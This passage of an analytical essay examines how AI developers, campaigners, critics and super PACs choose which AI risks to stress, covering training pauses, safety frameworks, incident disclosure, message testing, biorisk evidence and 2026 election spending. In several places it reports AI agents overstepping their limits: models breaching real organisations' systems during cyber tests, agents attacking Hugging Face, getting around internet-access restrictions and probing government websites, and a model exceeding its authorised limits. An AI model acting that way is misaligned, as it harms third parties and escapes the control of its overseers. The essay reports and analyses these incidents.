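| Anthropic restricts Mythos (April) | General sales, up to $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations | Defenders needed time to repair flaws | Publicity, and closer ties with large customers |
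| Anthropic halts cyber tests and some riskier training (July and August) | Several weeks of some work | Its models had reached real systems during tests | Less risk of another breach and the liability for it |
| OpenAI pauses some training (August) | Time in the race with its rivals | Its controls needed strengthening | A better answer to regulators and the Senate |
| OpenAI halts work on its most capable models (September) | More time, with no fixed end date | It wanted additional safeguards first | The same |
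| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Revenue from a new flagship model | The model exceeded its authorized limits | It avoids selling an unreliable product |

These costs can be smaller than they appear. Anthropic's $100 million in credits were for its own model, so the cost to Anthropic was the computing needed to run it, which is normally less than the price. After the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. A company that expects its free users to become paying customers might make the same offer for purely commercial reasons.

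Anthropic also later gave more partners access to Mythos. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. By October 2026, security teams could apply for one of three levels of access, which covered a newer version, Mythos 5.1. This matches the plan Anthropic announced in April to build safeguards first and then offer such models more widely. It also matches the way companies introduce an expensive product to selected customers before selling it to others, so the later releases don't support one explanation over the other.

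OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is weak evidence that the company fears human extinction. Businesses don't want an agent that ignores its limits, so even an executive who dismissed catastrophic risk might have delayed the release. The training pauses are somewhat better evidence, because they held up work that customers would not have seen for months. But OpenAI announced them while politicians and investigators were watching, and a company indifferent to the risk might have done the same to avoid harsher treatment.

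OpenAI was also falling behind Anthropic in revenue when it slowed down. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and OpenAI took in $6.7 billion, the first time Anthropic had earned more, according to Tech Brew's *The frontier race upset*. A pause does more harm to a company that is losing ground, which makes OpenAI's more credible. But a company that is behind also gains the most if everyone slows down, which Altman was calling for in September.

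A pause would be most convincing if a company began it before any accident, kept it up while rivals advanced, and let outsiders verify it. Simply having an unreleased model doesn't qualify, because all developers have them. Anthropic, for example, revealed in August that it had one more capable than Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026)).

### Risks that safety frameworks leave out

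A company's conduct also includes the dangers it chooses to test for. OpenAI's first safety framework, from December 2023, tracked cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, autonomous models, and persuasion, meaning the ability to change people's beliefs or behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion, saying it would handle it through other rules, such as its ban on using its products for political campaigning. It said it would reserve the framework for risks that were severe, measurable and hard to reverse, among other criteria. It defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

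Persuasion fits that definition poorly, so OpenAI had a principled reason to remove it from its framework. Removing it was also convenient, because the 2023 framework barred OpenAI from releasing a model whose risk on any tracked subject remained "high" after safeguards, and OpenAI had already rated its GPT-4o model "medium" for persuasion. That limit would have become harder to meet for a company whose main product is a chatbot. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. Google also sells a chatbot, so commercial interest doesn't dictate whether a developer tracks this kind of risk, and the evidence available that year didn't either.

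Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The standard is demanding, and the researchers acknowledge that a young field may fall short of industries with decades of practice. But a company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54 percent, so much of the shortfall was avoidable.

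Most of the companies scored near zero on commitments to look for dangers they hadn't already listed. They concentrated on fixed categories, mainly weapons and cyberattacks. For loss of control, they tended to describe research they hoped to do instead of measures they would take.

Stelling and colleagues also found phrases such as "may consider" attached to major decisions, including whether to pause. They found commitments that companies had weakened without a clear justification. Without a record of what changed and why, outsiders can't tell whether a revision was reasonable. However, the scores measure what companies wrote, and a company with a vague framework might still behave carefully. Several companies have since revised their frameworks, so the ranking may be out of date.

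### How quickly companies disclosed incidents

A company can't tell the public about an incident it hasn't noticed, but once it knows, any further delay is its choice.

Anthropic's models gained access to the systems of three real organizations during security tests dating back to April 2026. According to The Signal, the company halted its cyber tests on 23 July, identified the incidents the next day and notified the organizations on 27 July. It told the public on 30 July, about three months after the first breach but only six days after identifying the incidents. Two of the three organizations hadn't detected anything, so Anthropic might have been able to keep at least some of the incidents secret. It disclosed a fourth incident in September, which suggests that its first search was incomplete.

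OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and had acknowledged this by the end of the month. A full technical report followed on 26 August. Hugging Face was already investigating, so OpenAI would have taken a great risk by hiding its role. Its openness is therefore weaker evidence of candour than Anthropic's.

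OpenAI disclosed other incidents at different speeds. By 25 September it had reported that an agent got around limits on its internet access on 20 September. Around the same time, it disclosed that agents had probed US government websites during the summer, weeks or months earlier. The longer delay might be due to a slow investigation, a request from the government or reluctance to admit the probing. A company could rule out some of these explanations by publishing the date it discovered each incident.

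Google's best-documented delay in publishing test results involved Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company had promised governments that it would report on the safety of its major models, but it made this one available in March 2025 and published no safety information about it until three weeks later. Google described the early version as experimental, but people were already using it and couldn't know whether the missing results were good, bad or unfinished.

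California's SB 53 now requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Anthropic's six days and OpenAI's roughly ten would both have met the 15-day limit, but the law defines these incidents so narrowly that a break-in without injuries may not count. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so a company can meet the deadline without the public learning of the incident.

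According to Soni, OpenAI said on 16 September that it would regularly publish reports of unexpected or unauthorized behaviour by its models, and released the first six. Regular publication would make silence from OpenAI easier to interpret, because readers would notice a missing report. OpenAI would still decide which behaviour was unexpected enough to include.

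## How advocates, critics and rival lobbies choose which risks to stress

Campaigners, critics and lobbyists complain about what developers leave out, but they have to be selective too, because a leaflet has room for only a few sentences and a television advertisement lasts about 30 seconds. Some campaigners test which risks get the best response before choosing which to stress, and one group of advocates has published its results.

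### Messages chosen for their effect

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions, picking the most and the least compelling of four messages each time.

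Messages about jobs ranked first on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People were more likely to reject messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, with existential risk ranked last.

This method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show that warnings of extinction have no effect. Respondents have to pick a worst message every time, even if all four are good. Three messages are also too few to represent a theme reliably. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, lowered the score of the whole mental-health theme, which would otherwise have been neutral. A better-written warning of extinction might also have scored higher.

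Trippenbach and colleagues overstate their result when they call existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics" in their summary, since it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which are also a catastrophic risk, did better, especially among Trump voters and the oldest participants. The test therefore suggests that extinction is a hard subject to campaign on, but not that all catastrophic risks are.

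The researchers take the risk of extinction seriously, but they advise campaigners to start with concerns about jobs and children. They hope that public pressure on these subjects will produce safety tests, audits and liability rules that also reduce the larger dangers. They compare this to environmental politics, where separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security grew into a single cause. Advocates who follow this advice may talk most about risks they don't consider the most serious.

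Advocates have a good case for openly choosing which risks to stress. Lost jobs and harm to children matter in themselves, and people can support audits without believing that AI could cause extinction. Legislators also tend to neglect subjects that voters rank low, and voters rank AI low. By publishing their strategy, the researchers have let journalists and opponents examine it.

But the people who receive the leaflets probably won't read the paper. They will assume that the leaflets name the campaigners' greatest worry, and may support remedies that do nothing about the actual one. Someone worried about jobs might settle for retraining, and a parent for an age limit on chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that campaigns could get no further than such measures.

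Their advice on vivid stories is harder to defend. They explain that a case such as a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot can make people think such deaths are more common than they are, then recommend using this tendency to engage the public. A campaigner who does so goes beyond choosing a subject people care about, because the appeal works partly by giving them a mistaken idea of the risk.

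Starting a leaflet with jobs seems acceptable if the campaigner believes the warning and also mentions the larger worry there. The researchers didn't test a message that did both, so it isn't known how much support a campaigner would lose by including the larger worry.

### Footnotes about bioterrorism

Readers expect more from a policy paper than from a leaflet, because footnotes suggest evidence behind each claim. In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn checked the footnotes of *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper argued that some AI models may be too dangerous to release for anyone to download.

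1a3orn followed every citation about biological weapons that could be found and checked whether the source showed that a model provides information people couldn't easily get elsewhere, and whether it showed that lack of information is what stops people from making these weapons. If growing and testing a pathogen is 99.9 percent of the difficulty, a model that supplies all the missing knowledge removes only the other 0.1 percent.

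None of the sources gave good evidence on these points. The policy paper cited OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 to show that the model could re-engineer harmful compounds, but those compounds were publicly available online. It also cited Anthropic's summary of more than 150 hours of expert testing, which gave conclusions without data and described the effects as "likely small today". Another source left open whether chatbots teach people about such weapons any better than search engines. The main experiment behind the remaining claims had no control group.

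1a3orn called the result "an illusion of evidence" and blamed Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, which had paid for almost all the weak studies. Many readers accepted the criticism of the evidence but thought the accusation of propaganda went too far. Some pointed to a footnote in the policy paper, which said it did not claim that existing models were already too risky. 1a3orn conceded that the audit should have focused more on the difference between present and future models, but replied that the paper called for policies to start soon.

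A researcher who worked on a later experiment on the same subject also replied, agreeing that without a comparison group using only web search, the experiment couldn't show that current open models significantly increased the risk. The researcher still expected future models to do so. Another reader noted that Open Philanthropy had also funded research arguing that AI contributes little to biological risk. That funding, which the audit left out, weakens the claim that Open Philanthropy was paying for a predetermined conclusion.

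Another reader, who worked in biosecurity, said that researchers can't publish some of their evidence because it might help an attacker. 1a3orn answered that anyone who wants laws based on secret information has to be especially careful with the evidence they do publish. The same applies to developers who withhold test results for security reasons.

Researchers have since run the missing comparisons. In early 2024, OpenAI and the research organization RAND each found no statistically significant advantage for people who had a language model as well as the internet. In May 2025, Anthropic reported a small trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent on average, compared with 25 percent for those who had only the internet.

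Carrying out a laboratory plan is much harder than writing one. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks that resemble the steps needed to build a virus. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the group with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have hindered people slightly or helped them a lot.

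These results support 1a3orn's point that knowledge may not be the main obstacle, but they don't show that current models are safe, because the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025. *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argued that the models of that time were already dangerous and that better tests might come too late. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the researcher Richard Moulange predicts that AI agents will soon operate specialized biological tools for users, which a trial of chatbots would not measure. An advocate who cited only Anthropic's trial, or a sceptic who cited only the laboratory trial, would be as selective as the writers 1a3orn criticized.

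### The super PACs

Two political networks with opposite aims spent the most on messages about AI policy in 2026. Both work through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on US elections. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light federal regulation in place of state laws. Public First Action, which two former members of Congress founded to oppose it, wants stronger safeguards. The table combines figures from Koltai's *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026), Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

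| | Leading the Future | Public First Action |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders ($125 million) | Anthropic ($40 million) |
| Must name its donors | Yes | No |
| Group that addresses Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Group that addresses Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values PAC |
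| Spending on the 2026 midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates who won | At least 41 of 48, many in safe seats | 10 of 17 |

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe themselves as independent of these groups. According to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Anthropic gave money to Public First Action on the condition that it not be spent on elections. But such a donation still frees the group's other money for campaigning. The published totals are also hard to reconcile with the condition. Scripps reported before the election that the group had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. That would leave $40 million for elections, well short of $63 million. Other donors may have given more later, or the condition may cover only part of Anthropic's money.

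### What their advertisements mention

Koltai looked at more than 300 online video campaigns from the two networks and found that the ads often didn't mention AI. Leading the Future funded one that praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA" and another that called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior". Public First Action's affiliates also ran both pro-Trump and anti-Trump messages, depending on the voters they addressed.

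Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that Leading the Future deliberately copied the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 strategy, talking about whatever matters to voters, such as the economy or immigration, and avoiding the industry's own interests. Voters who chose a candidate because of such an advertisement therefore didn't endorse the candidate's views on AI. Donors sometimes didn't get the position they wanted on AI either. The network spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds in the Florida governor's race, NDTV Profit reported, and he later came out in favour of state AI regulation.

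Leading the Future names China more clearly than any other risk. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes one of the network's first advertisements, from December 2025, in which American Mission promoted Gober as a supporter of US technology investment in the race with China. American Mission spent about $372,000 to show it, according to Texas Public Radio's *AI-aligned super PACs are pouring millions into Texas congressional races* (2026). The network's spokesman also talks about American jobs.

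This matches what some of its funders say elsewhere. Marc Andreessen argued in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that the greatest risk of AI was that China would dominate it. Joe Lonsdale, another donor, accused the New York legislator Alex Bores of trying to "make us lose to China", Common Dreams reported. But it doesn't match everything Brockman has said. He was one of Altman's two co-authors on OpenAI's May 2023 post about "the possibility of existential risk", and in October 2026 Reuters contrasted his call for AI safeguards with his funding of a group that opposes regulation. He may think that only federal rules can work, but someone who saw only the advertisements would not learn that he considers the danger serious.

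The networks confronted each other directly in the Democratic primary for a New York congressional seat. One of the candidates was Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law that requires large AI developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents. In one advertisement, Think Big pointed to his past support from the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried and asked, "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?" (Los Angeles Times, *'I got crushed'*, 2026). A network that opposed his safety law was presenting itself as worried about safety. Think Big also attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company whose software US immigration officers use, according to *The Influence Machine*. It did not point out to viewers that Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir, was among the network's backers.

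Jobs and Democracy PAC told voters in its advertisements for Bores that he had seen "how dangerous unregulated AI could be", but didn't say what the danger was. In an interview with Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Bores accused his opponents of wanting control over workers, children and the environment. He didn't mention catastrophe in the interview, although preventing it is a main purpose of his law. He lost the primary after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million in his favour.

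Public First makes a similar choice when it describes itself. It says it represents voters worried about "the impacts of AI on kids, workers, consumers, and the American economy", according to Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms now has $200 million*. The leaders of Anthropic, the network's largest donor, warn about biological weapons and loss of control. The network's emphasis is much closer to the results of the message test than to Anthropic's stated fears. That doesn't show that those fears are false, since a sincere campaigner would also use messages that work. But voters who saw these advertisements would not learn what worries Anthropic.

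### Hidden sponsors

Voters can discount an advertisement if they know who paid for it, but names such as "Jobs and Democracy PAC" and "American Mission" make the funders hard to identify. A determined person can trace much of the money through federal records, but not past Public First Action, a nonprofit that can keep its donors secret. Anthropic announced its gifts to the group, but some other donors remain unknown.

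Leading the Future names its main donors but has faced other complaints about secrecy. The Campaign Legal Center, an ethics group, alleged that Think Big and American Mission concealed who was making their advertisements by each sending more than 90 percent of their spending to two Delaware corporations. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reported the unproven allegation.

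The network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, also promoted its views through influencers on TikTok and Instagram who didn't disclose the sponsorship, according to a 2026 WIRED report cited in Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026). This is worse than a one-sided television advertisement because viewers may think they are hearing a friend's independent opinion, and so have no reason to discount it.

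Build American AI also boasted of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements to recruit them, or roughly a dollar each. The number therefore reflects the group's advertising budget as much as the popularity of its cause, though the people who signed up may well agree with the group, and most campaigns advertise for supporters.

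The groups that monitor this spending are selective too. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, launched a website called "AI Money Watch" to track Leading the Future, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry's*. The site was not set up to track Public First Action, although that network also gets its money largely from the AI industry. In The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*, an adviser to Demand Progress's political arm said he would prefer to have none of these PACs but was glad that some of the money supported regulation. He was open about his preference, but people who use the tracker will see only part of the industry's influence.

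### Critics who put present harms first

Some critics think that warnings of extinction are a distraction, though the survey experiments found little sign that they distract ordinary readers. The best-known statement of this view came in March 2023, when Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers responded to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They argued that the letter dwelt on hypothetical dangers and neglected the exploitation of workers, the taking of data without permission, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Concentration of power is a structural risk that none of the largest listed companies acknowledged in their documents, so these critics were drawing attention to something developers tend to omit.

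*Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026) dismisses the larger dangers more completely. It argues that stories of escaping AI agents attract press coverage and impress investors, while the companies themselves pose a greater threat to the environment. Such stories can be true even if they help the companies, and OpenAI's agents did attack Hugging Face. Zeteo published the essay alongside one by Nate Soares, who believes AI could kill everyone, so its subscribers could compare the two.

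In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the British campaign Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) says there is no evidence that AI can recursively improve itself. By then Anthropic had reported that its models led about a quarter of its AI research work. Jones could reasonably have objected that the company had produced the figure itself, or that automated research is not the same as runaway improvement. Instead he says there is no evidence, and so does not address the harder question of how good the evidence is. He also lists loss of control among the predictions that have not come true, without discussing the summer's security incidents.

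Yet Jones accepts that rogue AI could build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and complains that exaggerated predictions make people take these risks less seriously. His jokes about "Tech Bros" can make it easy to miss that he shares some of their concerns and disagrees with them partly about probability and tone.

Critics can also fail the test that people apply to developers. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed were about equally worried by discrimination and misalignment. A critic who writes constantly about discrimination and ridicules concern about misalignment departs from the experts' view as much as a company that does the reverse, though either may have good reasons to do so.

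Advocates of tougher rules also choose harms with elections in mind. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which campaigns ran advertisements about holding technology companies accountable. The most common themes were the cost of living, data centres and corruption in Washington, though some candidates warned of AI's dangers. The group considers it decisive that so many campaigns reached the same conclusion after polling and message testing. But campaigns share consultants and copy each other, and polling measures what wins votes rather than how serious each risk is.

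The Tech Oversight Project is openly partisan and calls a Democratic win "our victory". In *Elections 2026* (2026), a library of super PAC advertisements, the group accuses the industry of enriching itself at the expense of jobs, children's safety, the environment and civil rights. The list doesn't include catastrophe, perhaps because the group doubts the danger or thinks other harms persuade more voters.

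### Companies that call the warnings harmful

Some companies argue that the warnings do damage. On a podcast in January 2026, Jensen Huang of Nvidia complained that respected people had hurt the industry with stories about the end of the world. He said such stories discourage investment that would make AI safer and more useful. He could be right, since frightened investors may withhold money that safety research needs. But his argument leaves out that fear can also attract money to safety research, as Open Philanthropy's grants show.

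Nvidia's commercial interest is obvious, so Huang can't mislead people about his motives as easily as a sponsor who hides behind an influencer can. The Los Angeles Times reported that Nvidia did not have its own PAC in early 2026, so election records are weaker evidence of its political aims than of Brockman's. Huang's interviews and the company's lobbying are better evidence of Nvidia's aims.

Groups can stress the same risk and draw opposite conclusions from it. Leading the Future uses competition with China to argue against strict regulation of American developers. Anthropic uses it to argue for limiting exports of advanced chips, which would slow its Chinese competitors. Huang, who wants to sell Nvidia's chips in China, argues that such limits encourage China to develop its own. Each conclusion suits the company or donors behind it. Because all three cite China, counting mentions of it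 would miss most of their disagreement.

### Why campaigners get more latitude

Most of these speakers do better than developers on the five-question test for misleading emphasis, because they rarely know much that their audience can't find out, and many of them plainly argue for a cause. An opponent can answer a campaigner who talks only about children by citing public evidence on jobs or biological weapons. Outsiders can't do the same when a developer mentions only the test its model passed, because they don't know about the one it failed.

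A campaigner loses this excuse by claiming to be impartial or by hiding who pays. People who write policy papers ask readers to trust their summary of the evidence, so they should meet a higher standard than people who write leaflets. The influencers who didn't disclose their funding fail to meet even the lower standard. Declaring an interest also doesn't excuse a false statement. A campaigner may choose to talk about biological weapons, but may not claim that an experiment proved something it didn't test.

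A developer should not gain a campaigner's freedom to choose which risks to stress just by funding a campaign. If Anthropic or OpenAI funded an advertisement about how safe or dangerous its own models were, its private test results would still matter, even if the advertisement carried another group's name.
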